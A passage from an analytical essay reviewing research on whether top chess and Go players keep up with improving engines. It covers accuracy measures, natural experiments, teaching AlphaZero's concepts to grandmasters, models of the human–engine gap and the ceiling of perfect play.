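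Their main measure is accuracy, which they adapted from the method that the chess site Lichess uses. Lichess first converts the engine's evaluation c, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c)).

It then scores each move by the number of percentage points d that the move gives away:

accuracy = 103.17 × e^(−0.04354 × d) − 3.17.

A move that loses nothing scores 100. Evaluations in pawns are converted to winning chances because the same loss in pawns can matter a lot in one position and very little in another. A player who goes from one pawn ahead to one pawn behind loses about 18 percentage points, and the move scores about 44. A player who goes from eight pawns ahead to six also loses two pawns, but only about 5 percentage points, and the move scores about 80. The move scores are combined into an accuracy for the whole game, and Bilalić and colleagues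 averaged each player's accuracy over the games they played in a year.

The researchers also recorded the average loss in hundredths of a pawn, the loss in winning chances and how often the player chose the engine's own move. Separately, they counted errors of at least half a pawn, one pawn and two pawns.

The top 20 played at about the same level from 1985 until the mid to late 1990s. They then improved gradually until the early 2010s, leveled off, and declined in 2020 and 2021. A statistical search for sudden changes found none in the top players' accuracy. It found a clear jump for the juniors around 1999, when strong programs and the internet were reaching ordinary homes. It also found a jump for the seniors in the mid-2010s, but few of them played in the earlier years, so this jump may reflect better data.

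Elite players improved modestly between 1995 and 2010. Strittmatter and colleagues, who studied only world champions and their opponents, found that the share of moves matching the engine's choice rose by more than 8% over those years. Bilalić and colleagues found a rise of about 2% for the top 20 players. Over the same period, the top engine rating on the Swedish list went from 2306 to 3227. This period best fits the idea that the gap widens while people improve.

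### What the correlation can show

Bilalić and colleagues also correlated the rating of each year's best publicly available program, taken mostly from the Swedish list, with the players' average accuracy. The correlation was 0.75 for the top 20, 0.57 for the juniors and 0.52 for the seniors. The researchers took this as a sign that the best players improved along with the engines.

Any two series that rise over the same years will correlate, whether or not they are connected. The numbers of games in chess databases, strong tournaments and children with professional coaches probably all grew between 1985 and 2021, and each would correlate with engine ratings too. The paper describes a link between *rates* of improvement, but the calculation used yearly levels. A stricter test would compare year-to-year changes to see whether players improved more after engines had improved sharply.

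On a rough reading, the two curves don't move together in that way. Engines gained almost 500 points between 1985 and 1995 while the top players did not improve, perhaps because a player can learn little from a weaker program. The engines' leap in 2008 has no visible counterpart in human play either. Engines very likely contributed to the slow rise in human play between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, since top players by then used them every day. But so did databases and online play, and the correlation can't separate their effects.

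The correlation also does not measure the size of the gap, because it ignores how steeply each series rises. Engine ratings on the Swedish list rose by 1,751 points between 1985 and 2021, but the coefficient would still be 0.75 if every change in those ratings had been a hundredth as large. A strong correlation can therefore occur whether the gap widens every year or closes.

### No visible gain from neural engines

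Bilalić and colleagues found no improvement among top chess players after engines with neural evaluations appeared, though they had expected some because these engines had transformed opening play in Go. Carlsen is the most telling case, because he had called AlphaZero his hero and visibly changed his style, sacrificing pieces for long-term activity. He went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, but by the study's measures his play in those years was slightly below his own peak of 2012–2013.

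The difference between the two games is plausibly due to how much the available programs improved. Go professionals went from programs much weaker than themselves to programs much stronger within a couple of years. Chess players had already studied with superhuman engines for a decade, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the neural ones added fewer than 30 points to a lead of about 700. Players who couldn't absorb most of what there was to learn from the older engines would gain little from slightly stronger ones.

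However, the study covers only a short period after the new engines appeared. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, arrived in 2018, and Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation in 2020. The data end in 2021, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years, when many players competed from home. That leaves about two ordinary years in which a gain could have appeared. Tournaments with shorter thinking times had also become more common, which may have lowered the quality of moves. The finding rules out a large and immediate effect like the one in Go, but not a slow one.

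The plateau before that is harder to explain away. From 2013 to 2019, the best players' accuracy, measured throughout against Stockfish 16, hardly changed. Over the same period, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 288 points, and the strongest engine available went from far below Stockfish 16 to somewhere near it.

### What flat ratings can hide

Those who doubt that the gap is widening can fairly object that the ratings in the first table compare people only with one another, so they would stay flat if everybody improved equally. Sonas noted in 2003 that improving humans play against other improving humans. Carlsen's 2014 rating record may still stand only because nobody has since been as far ahead of their rivals as he was then.

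Carlsen's recent decline illustrates the problem. He may be playing worse at 36 than he did at 23, which would fit Howard's estimate that players now peak at about 30, or he may be playing as well as ever against opponents who have caught up.

Ratings based on move quality avoid this difficulty, and one such list places several young players well above their official ratings. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) gave Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan 2898 in November 2026, when his Elo rating was 2778. Everyone in the top ten was rated 49 to 221 points higher on this list than on FIDE's. This could mean that today's elite players are stronger than their Elo ratings indicate. But the list ranks players by XPAR rating, so the top is bound to include many whom the method happens to favor. The comparison also depends on how ChessDS matched its scale to Elo.

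Research on older games gives the reply less support than one might expect. The average ratings of the top ten and top fifty players rose from the late 1980s and then leveled off. According to Howard, studies that graded players' moves suggest that the rise reflected stronger play, although many people attributed it to inflation. The studies also suggest that a player rated 2700 today is about as strong as one rated 2700 in 1971. If so, human ratings have kept roughly the same meaning for half a century, though nothing in the rating system guarantees this, and the recent plateau would mean that the best players stopped improving much.

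From 2014 to 2023, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 291 points, partly because of faster hardware. If points on the two scales are worth roughly the same, human players who kept pace would have improved enough, without their ratings showing it, to score about 84% against the players of 2014. Carlsen, Caruana and Nakamura were already among the best that year, so each of them would have to beat his younger self by about that margin. There is no improvement close to that size in the move data, which run to 2021. A new generation may have raised the level since then, but it would have had to make up for most of a decade in which the engines kept improving and the best players, judging by their moves, did not.

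## The view that teaching lifts weaker players more than the best

The best chess players have improved little since the early 2010s, but most people who study with engines are much weaker and have much more left to learn. On the third view, engines mainly raise the level of ordinary and weaker experts, while the best engines improve faster than the best players can.

Suppose an engine is rated 3500, a champion 2800 and an ordinary master 2400. After a few years of study, the master has gained 200 points and the champion 20, while the engine has gained 150. The master is now 220 points behind the champion instead of 400, and 1050 behind the engine instead of 1100. The champion has gone from 700 points behind the engine to 830. An average over many masters and a few champions would show people catching up with the engine, even though the champions had fallen further behind.

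Weaker players are likely to gain more from teaching because they make more mistakes, and larger ones, which a simple rule can often correct. A champion's remaining errors tend to depend on details of the position, so correcting one may do little to prevent the next. Two large studies, one in Go and one in chess, compare how much players of different strengths gained once they had access to engines.

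### Which Go professionals gained most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, used Leela Zero to grade 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players, taking the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019. They date the arrival of useful engines to February 2017, when an update gave the program Leela a neural network like AlphaGo's. Shin and colleagues used a turning point eight months later, the release of Leela Zero.

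Before February 2017, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move. Afterward they lost 0.756 points less, or about 30%, when Choi and colleagues held both the player and the opponent constant. Moves that reduced a player's chances of winning by ten points or more also became about a third less frequent, though they are uncommon in the opening, at roughly one per player in every eight games.

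The gain built up gradually. Loss per move shrank by 0.007 points a quarter before the release and by about 0.12 points a quarter afterward. On the fitted line, the gain grew from about 0.2 points in the second quarter of 2017 to 1.3 points, or roughly half of the original loss, by the end of 2019.

These results show no plateau, but a straight line couldn't show one, and the data end less than three years after the release. The improvement must have slowed before long, because another nine or ten quarters at that pace would have brought the average loss to zero, and professionals would have been playing the opening as well as the reference engine by 2022. The study can't show when the improvement slowed.

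Younger players gained more. Choi and colleagues split the professionals at the median age of 27 and found that the younger half improved by 0.20 more points per move than the older half. When they used three age groups, the youngest and middle thirds gained 0.34 and 0.25 points more, respectively, than the oldest. This helped younger players win more often against older ones. Their winning rate rose from 53.1% to 58.5%, although the advantage shrinks to 2.4 percentage points in a regression that accounts for rank and other differences.

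Professionals in China and South Korea also improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted much less interest. Google's index of searches for AlphaGo was 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan. Nobody recorded which professionals studied with engines or for how long, so age and country have to serve as proxies for engine use. Young players and those in China and South Korea may have improved more because they used engines more, or because they learned more from each hour with them.

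Weaker players improved more than the best, but the difference was smaller than the third view would suggest. At its greatest, the improvement was 49.3% for the bottom fifth of players and 44.8% for the top tenth. The gap between professionals narrowed mostly because everybody's losses fell by nearly the same proportion. For example, if weak professionals had started at a loss of 3 points per move and strong ones at 2, those percentages would leave them at about 1.5 and 1.1, shrinking the gap from 1 point to 0.4.

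Even the bottom fifth are professionals, so the study can't show what engines do for amateurs. It also concentrates on the opening, where the best players learned most. When Choi and colleagues extended the analysis to the first 180 moves, the younger players' extra gain fell from 0.203 points per move to 0.050. About two-thirds of that smaller gain came from the first 30 moves, leaving about 0.02 points per move for the next 150. Shin and colleagues found no improvement after move 50.

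Choi and colleagues suggest that engines help most in the opening because players have so many options there, and that positions become easier to evaluate as the board fills up. But professionals lose the most per move in the middlegame, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Shin and colleagues suggested a more likely reason: middlegame positions vary too much to yield general lessons. If so, the near-equal gains of strong and weak professionals may hold only for the opening, the easiest part of Go to teach.

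### Chess computers and the Iron Curtain

Better evidence that weaker players gain more comes from an earlier period, when chess computers were still weaker than the best players. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977, and several manufacturers soon sold stronger and cheaper models. Players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989, because no Soviet company made a competitive one and a Western embargo blocked imports of devices with microchips. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this delay as a natural experiment.

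They followed about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union through more than 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000. Their basic equation resembles the one that Shin and colleagues used for conscripts:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + β × accessᵢₜ + ageᵢₜ + δₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is the performance of player i in year t, ageᵢₜ accounts for the usual rise and decline over a career, and αᵢ and δₜ again account for the player and the period. Access is 1 for Western Europeans from 1977 and for Soviet players from 1989, and 0 before then. β is the gain in performance from living where people could buy a chess computer.

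The average gain was about 11 Elo points, which raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 points in a hundred games. The effect of training with a computer was probably larger, because the study counts all West German chess players as having access to one, while only about one in six owned one in a 1987 survey. Ratings also understate the improvement, because Western players mostly played one another and were improving together. In games between the two regions, access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points.

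The timing supports the view that computers caused the Western advantage. Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference in trend between the regions before 1977, a Western advantage while only Western players had computers, and convergence after 1989. The convergence is weaker evidence than the earlier divergence because the end of the Soviet Union also changed much else in Soviet players' lives.

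Another check uses the fact that the early machines always opened the same way with White, so people usually played White when they trained against them. Loss per move in tournaments fell by 0.71 hundredths of a pawn in games with White and by 0.38 in games with Black. A larger fall with White is as expected, but the difference between the two figures is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

The gains went mainly to players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. Gaessler and Piezunka say in some passages that only these players benefited, and in others that they benefited "predominantly". The second wording seems to fit their regressions better, since stronger players also show a smaller positive effect. The researchers use a player's rating in a given year both to assign the player to a group and to measure the result, which could distort the comparison. However, the pattern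 became much weaker when they treated the computers as 250 or 500 points stronger, which suggests that the machines' actual strength mattered.

The gap between weaker and stronger players widened in absolute terms. Between 1980 and 1988 the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7.1 points among Western players and by 14.8 among Soviet players. If the Soviet figure shows what would have happened in the West without computers, computers prevented about half of the growth in inequality there.

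Training with machines also had a small drawback. A serious blunder by the opponent raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to machines, but by a little under 30 for Western players with access. Gaessler and Piezunka think that people who practice against consistent machines get less experience in punishing human mistakes.

### A teacher has to be stronger than the student

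The two studies differ on who gains, perhaps mostly because the programs differed in strength. In the early 1980s, an amateur could learn a good deal from a commercial chess computer, but a grandmaster could learn little. Chess computers then surpassed players one level at a time. Go programs surpassed all the professionals almost at once, so every professional had a stronger teacher at the same time, and all of them improved by a similar proportion.

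Choi and colleagues found further support for this in Crazy Stone, an older Go program rated just under 2000 on a scale that puts the best humans at around 3800. Professionals' moves did not improve after its release in 2015. The machines of the 1980s could help tournament players of similar absolute rating because many of those players were weaker than the machines.

Part of the third view, then, describes a temporary effect. Weaker players benefit first because an improving engine reaches their level first, and this advantage should disappear once the engine is better than everybody. But this doesn't explain the whole view. Chess engines have been stronger than every human for about twenty years, yet the quality of the best players' moves leveled off in the early 2010s, when they could consult a far stronger engine whenever they liked. Either they had little left that a human could learn,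 or the engines' moves and evaluations were a poor way to teach what remained.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The strongest evidence that the very best players can still learn comes from a Google DeepMind experiment. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. PNAS published a version of the work in 2025.

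Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, so that a position contains more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. They write this direction as a vector v and define the concept score of a position with activations z as the dot product v·z. The method cannot find ideas that the network represents in a more complicated way.

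To look for advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and kept only positions in which they preferred different moves. In each position they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then solved

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜⱼ for every step t and every rejected line j.

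The activations z⁺ₜ come from step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜⱼ from the same step of rejected line j. The conditions require the chosen line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected ones at each step. For plans to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every condition, so a working version also needs a minimum difference between the chosen and rejected lines.

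The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. Schut and colleagues first tested the approach on concepts that people had already labeled. In cases they had not used to find the vectors, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and about 76% of the time for the concepts in Stockfish's evaluation. Pushing the network's activations in the direction of a well-identified strategic concept also made it solve more puzzles on that theme, so the vectors capture something that affects which moves it chooses.

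Many of the vectors found in AlphaZero's own games were useless for teaching because they described familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. The researchers removed these in two stages. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept each vector represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions typical of the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Student networks trained on the concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

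The second stage tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They extracted a set of basic directions from each collection and measured how accurately a combination of k of them could reproduce the concept vector. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error than those from human games for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original vectors survived both stages.

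A concept counts as novel here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games. A grandmaster may still know the concept, and the human games could differ from AlphaZero's in style as well as in knowledge. The grandmasters did call several of the moves new or unnatural, which is some reassurance.

For the lessons, the researchers picked positions in which the chosen line scored higher on the concept than the rejected line throughout, then filtered them for quality. One of the four grandmasters was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main line of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

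| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Implied number of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and only then brought it back. In one line, this weakness allowed a queen sacrifice four moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but two of the four new ones. But on another concept, which involved valuing space and activity over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle and missed it in a later one.

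All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth did so by only one puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Luck alone would rarely produce a rise that large if the puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent. But the second set may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues warn that difficulty varied.

The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem. After a dozen solutions, a strong player can work out that the answer is usually a quiet or strange-looking move and start to prefer such moves without understanding the concept. When the student was a network, the researchers controlled for this sort of general learning by also training it on random positions. They could have controlled for it in the grandmasters by having a second group study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then take the same final test.

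The scoring also leaves some doubt about how much the players improved, because it measures how often they matched AlphaZero's move, and another move may be almost as good. It may understate what the grandmasters learned, since they often mentioned the right move in their written comments and then chose a different one.

No one tested the grandmasters under match conditions, where they would have had a clock, an opponent and no hint that the position contained something special. Players solve a position more easily when they know there is something to find than when they have to notice it themselves hours into a game. It is also unknown whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later.

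In the experiment, players rated above 2700 probably learned something from a few dozen examples, which makes it hard to argue that elite players have nothing left to learn from engines. But the examples came from the small fraction of concepts that another network could learn easily, so the results are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's strength a person could absorb. Nobody has shown that such lessons raise a player's rating by as much as ten points.

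### Whether the strongest play rests on human ideas

How far teaching can go depends partly on whether engines use concepts that people can follow. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six familiar concepts inside an 18-layer chess network that plays at about the level of a strong grandmaster without any search. The concepts included knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the center. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a layer's activations whether a position contained a given concept.

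In the early layers, Lomasov and colleagues' best method was right about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15, its accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65%, and guessing would achieve about 50%. Accuracy was also lower in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. For knight outposts, it fell from 83.6 to 72.4% when the researchers trained the classifier on ordinary chess and tested it on the variant. They conclude that the network moves away from human ideas as it gets closer to choosing a move.

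If the same were true of the strongest engines, the knowledge the best players lack would be the hardest to put into human terms, which would help explain why they learn slowly. But a simpler explanation for the fading is that the last layers only have to produce a move, so they can discard a description of the position once earlier layers have used it.

The results for AlphaZero also suggest that the fading is a feature of one network or one method rather than a consequence of playing well. Schut and colleagues took strategic concepts from the same collection of test positions and could still detect them with 90 to 92% accuracy in AlphaZero's late layers. The network in which the concepts faded is also weaker than AlphaZero. However, the two teams defined and tested the concepts differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

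Top players have learned some of what engines discover without any special teaching method. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, gives an example. During 40 days of training without human games, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people play in Go. It later dropped some of them in favor of its own, which the best professionals now study and play. Because corner sequences are easy to copy, this shows that top players adopt an engine's discoveries, but not that they understand the reasons for them.

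Explanations in words might convey more of an engine's reasoning than moves and evaluations alone. DecodeChess, a software project from 2017, tries to derive such explanations from an engine's search tree, and later researchers have used language models to connect chess moves with text. A player would learn from a good explanation which features of the position made the move work, and therefore when to try it again. Researchers could test this by giving one group of players the explanations and another only the moves and evaluations, then comparing their play in new positions. A fluent explanation that doesn't match the engine's reasons for a move could make players more confident without improving their play.

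### Learning with a delay

Whether people keep up depends on how fast they learn compared with how fast the engine improves. Suppose the engine gains g Elo points a year, and people reach each level L years after the engine did. At any moment they are behind by whatever the engine has gained in the last L years, so

gap = g × L.

If the engine gains 40 points a year and people lag 10 years behind it, the gap stays at 400 points. People improve as fast as the engine but still score only about 9 points in a hundred games against it. A gain of 40 points a year is realistic for chess, since the top rating on the Swedish list rose by an average of 44 points a year between 1990 and 2023.

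A fixed delay could arise if people learn faster when there is more to learn. Suppose engines gain g points a year and people make up a fraction k of the current gap each year. The gap then changes by g − k × gap each year and settles at g/k, where the two terms are equal. If g is 40 points and k is a tenth, the gap settles at 400 points, the same as with a delay of 10 years. A better teaching method would raise k. Doubling k would halve the gap to 200 points, and it would stay there as long as people kept learning at the new rate.

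If human learning levels off instead, the gap grows by the engine's full yearly gain. At 40 points a year, a gap of 400 points becomes 800 after ten years. A new teaching method that gives people a single boost of 100 points reduces the gap once, and the engine makes up the difference in two and a half years. If people gain 10 points a year and the engine still gains 40, the gap grows by 30 points and the delay by nine months every year.

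The plateau among the best chess players fits the case in which learning levels off. Engines caught up with them around 2006, so the delay was zero then. The human rating record has since risen by only 31 points, less than an engine gains in one year at the assumed pace. The delay has therefore grown by almost a year every year, to close to twenty years in 2026. This comparison rests on human and engine ratings that were only roughly aligned in 2006, and ratings don't always show an improvement that all the top players share. But even if the best players are really 100 points stronger than in 2006, the delay is still more than seventeen years.

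The model in which people close a tenth of the gap each year fits the evidence poorly. If the gap was zero in 2006 and engines gained 40 points a year, the model predicts a gap of about 350 points in 2026 and a human improvement of about 450. Nothing in the record of elite moves suggests an improvement near that size. Learning also slowed as the gap widened, whereas in the model a wider gap produces faster learning.

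Go is harder to classify. Professionals were still improving when Choi and colleagues' data end in late 2019, and the signs of a plateau since then come mostly from style and opening choices. A single boost and a long delay would look much the same over so few years. Telling them apart would require grading professional moves from 2022 onward with the same reference engine and checking whether the loss kept shrinking.

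Weaker players can keep pace with the engine for longer than champions can, because they can still learn what the champions already know, but only until they have learned it. A master who is 400 points below the champion and gains 40 points a year would match the engine's progress for ten years, and would then have reached the level at which the champions stopped improving.

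## How the choice of measure decides whether the gap grows or shrinks

Go professionals lose less per move than they did before 2017, while the best chess engines have pulled further ahead of the best chess players. These findings come from different games and also use different measures. The Go finding compares players with their own past, while the chess finding compares them with the engines of the day. Both trends could occur in a single game over the same years, so learning could narrow the gap by the first measure even as the gap widens by the second.

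### What a fixed reference engine leaves out

Shin and colleagues graded every move with the same engine, so the Human-AI Gap can't measure progress by engines. Their results would have been the same even if a far stronger program had appeared in 2019.

To measure how far people are from the best engine of their own day, a study would have to change the engine from year to year and keep the grader the same. For each position that a person faced in year t, it would calculate

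gap = V(position after the move of year t's best engine) − V(position after the person's move),

where V comes from one later grader that is stronger than both. Researchers could run a 2018 engine on positions from 2018, a 2024 engine on positions from 2024, and have a current engine grade all the moves with a long search.

A human move and an engine move should be compared from the same position, because people and engines reach different kinds of positions. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found that people assisted by engines reached positions with fewer reasonable moves than engines did on their own. A player who prefers simple positions can also have a low loss without being stronger.

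Their study does part of what is needed, since it rated engines from different years on one scale of move quality. Engines of 2007–2008 were rated 2985 and engines of 2013 were rated 3083, a gain of 98 points. When the researchers ignored everything after move 60, the gain shrank to 40 points, about the size of the margin of error. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) applied an earlier version of the method to elite human tournaments held between 1996 and early 2012 and found a rating of 2742. Together, the figures put the best human players roughly 340 points behind the engines of 2013. They don't show how that gap changed, because neither work rates people and engines year by year.

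A grader weaker than the engine it grades can also distort the measured gap. It may record a move as a mistake when the move is better than its own choice, which makes the strongest engines look closer to people than they are. At the search depths that Regan and colleagues used, their graders played at about 2700, far below the engines they were grading. The University at Buffalo's seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) put a more recent grading setup at 3100 to 3200 and describe its estimates above about 3100 as unreliable. To grade today's best engine properly, researchers must either search much longer than it did or wait for a better engine.

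Shin and colleagues argue that a grader has to be stronger than the people it grades. Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, disagree, at least when the aim is to rank people. They graded the moves of fourteen world champions with Crafty, a program rated only about 2620, and again with the much stronger Rybka 3. The rankings were very similar, although Karpov and Kasparov changed places, but the size of the losses differed considerably between the two programs. A weak grader can therefore be good enough to show which of two players is better, but a claim about a gap depends on how much better that player is.

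The engine used to grade play can also favor one side. Regan had used Rybka 3 to compare engines with human-engine teams, but many of those teams had relied on earlier versions of Rybka. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* explains that he repeated the work with Stockfish 4, an unrelated engine.

### A difference can shrink while a ratio grows

Even with a perfect grader, the gap can shrink when measured as a difference but grow when measured as a ratio. If people's average loss per move falls from 10 units to 8 while the best engine's falls from 2 to 1, the difference shrinks from 8 units to 7, but the ratio of people's loss to the engine's grows from 5 to 8.

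Measuring against a fixed reference engine shows neither result, because it counts the human improvement without subtracting the engine's progress. If the evaluations are accurate, the measured human loss falls from 8 to 6 when the earlier engine's moves are the standard, and from 9 to 7 when the later engine's moves are. Both drops equal the full human improvement of 2.

Loss per move is a matter of differences, whereas Elo ratings would seem to be a matter of ratios, because every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. But those are odds of winning, and how they depend on the size of a player's mistakes is a separate question. For players rated between 2200 and 2700, Regan fitted a straight line:

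rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error.

Error here is measured in pawns per move and scaled down in positions where one side is well ahead. Along a straight line, the same reduction in error always corresponds to the same rating gain, so within this range a rating gap behaves like a difference in loss. Engines lie outside the range, and the line may not extend to them.

When many games are drawn, the engine's rating lead can shrink even as its ratio of wins to losses grows. Suppose perfect play leads to a draw and a player loses only by making a decisive mistake. The person makes one in 10% of games and the engine in 2%, independently, and a game in which both do so counts as a draw. The engine then wins 9.8% of games and loses 1.8%, for an expected score of 0.54. If the person improves to 8% and the engine to 1%, the engine wins 7.9% and loses 0.9%, for an expected score of 0.535. Its rating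 lead falls from 28 points to 24, but its wins per loss rise from 5.4 to 8.6.

When most games are draws, the expected score and the rating depend on how many more mistakes one player makes than the other, while the win-loss record depends on the ratio of their mistakes. This helps explain why engine tests that avoid drawish openings show larger gains.

### The ceiling of perfect play

In the same example, the engine's score rises only slightly as it approaches perfection. If the person keeps making a decisive mistake in 10% of games, the engine's expected score is 0.54 when it errs in 2%, 0.545 when it errs in 1%, and 0.55 when it never errs. An engine that never errs can score higher only if its opponent makes decisive mistakes more often.

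Checkers has a known ceiling of this kind. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backward from the end of the game to find the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the opening until every line the proof needed had a settled result. The resulting program cannot lose, even to future programs.

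Their earlier checkers program, Chinook, was much stronger than any human by 1996, and faster processors have widened its lead since. But Marion Tinsley, the best human player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He might have lost more often to a perfect program than to his mostly human opponents, but someone who errs so rarely would still draw nearly every game against it, so a match score would show almost no gap.

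A program can avoid ever worsening its result and still score fewer points than it could. The checkers proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent blunders. Against people, a program that chose at random among moves that keep the draw might score worse than an imperfect engine whose moves are hard for them to answer.

*Fairer Chess* (2021) reports that AlphaZero drew 98% of the 10,000 games it played against itself in 2020, at a minute a move. Nobody has solved chess, so this could mean either that AlphaZero was close to perfect or that a program playing itself rarely exploits mistakes it can't detect. Matches between different engines are more informative. Stockfish won the final of the main engine championship in April 2026 by 59 to 41, according to a forum thread started by Uski (2026), *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. The loser had scored between 40.5 and 48 in each of the seven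 previous finals, so the top two engines show no drift toward equality. However, these finals usually start from openings chosen to produce decisive games, so the results distinguish the engines but don't establish that the difference would matter from a balanced start.

Some estimates of how much room for improvement remains use the rating formula. If the best engine could score at least 25% against every possible opponent, no opponent could be rated more than about 190 points above it. According to the University at Buffalo notes, this is plausible for Stockfish 17 on ordinary hardware with plenty of time, provided it varies its moves so that nobody can prepare for its errors. Regan had earlier applied the same reasoning to people. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against perfect play, an expected score of 0.01, perfect play could be rated no higher than about 3600. Neither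 assumption can be tested without a perfect opponent.

The estimated rating of a player who makes no errors depends on the measure. In the Buffalo data, a straight line through the average error reaches zero at a rating of about 3190, while one through the share of moves matching the engine reaches 100% at over 5000. The limits of the engine used to grade the moves probably explain much of the difference.

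### Testing engines against exact solutions

Researchers can compare an engine directly with perfect play in games and endgames they have solved. The results suggest caution about calling any engine nearly perfect. Two leading programs for awari, an African board game played with seeds, were considered nearly perfect until researchers solved the game and found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that AlphaZero-style programs also learned to play Connect Four well without consistently matching its exact solution.

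In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) ran this test on the strongest open-source Go program, which many professionals use for study. They started from 22 endgame problems in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. Safe stones divide each board into small separate contests, so an exact solver can analyze each contest on its own and then work out the best order in which to play them. Husna and Müller limited KataGo to searching 100 positions per move and compared a weak neural network with a strong one.

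| Test positions | Number | Weak network correct | Strong network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| The same problems with contests clearly separated | 22 | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played endgames | 126 | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| Positions from reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The two networks are about 6,400 Elo points apart on a scale based on KataGo's games against itself. On the easiest positions, their success rates differ by only 2.3 percentage points, but the weak network makes nearly ten times as many mistakes. On the original problems, their success rates differ by 30 percentage points. Comparing success rates on an easy test can therefore make the gap look almost closed even when the weak network makes many more mistakes.

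The strong network, searching 500 positions per move, played complete games against the exact solver from winning positions. It kept the win 90.8% of the time on the perfectly played endgames and every time on the reduced problems. A program that finds a correct move 98% of the time can still lose one game in eleven, because a single mistake may give up the win.

Searching longer didn't reliably help, as the strong network's success first rose and then fell when Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 positions. In one problem, it spent almost its whole search on a losing move and little on the only winning one. These are constructed puzzles decided by half a point, and there are only 22 of them, so the failures are weak evidence of how often KataGo errs in ordinary games. But they do show that its choice is not a safe substitute for perfect play. Husna and Müller also cite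 programs that other researchers trained to exploit KataGo, which beat it in more than 97% of games even when it used some search. An engine can therefore be far above people in normal play and still be far from perfect in positions that its training covered poorly.

### Tasks with no ceiling in reach

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, studied the effect of a ceiling in general terms. They compare leading AI models with cheaper ones that also improve, but more slowly. Let P(C) be performance given an amount of effective computing power C, which grows by a factor b each year for the leader and by a smaller factor a for the follower. If P can never exceed some maximum, then

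P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows.

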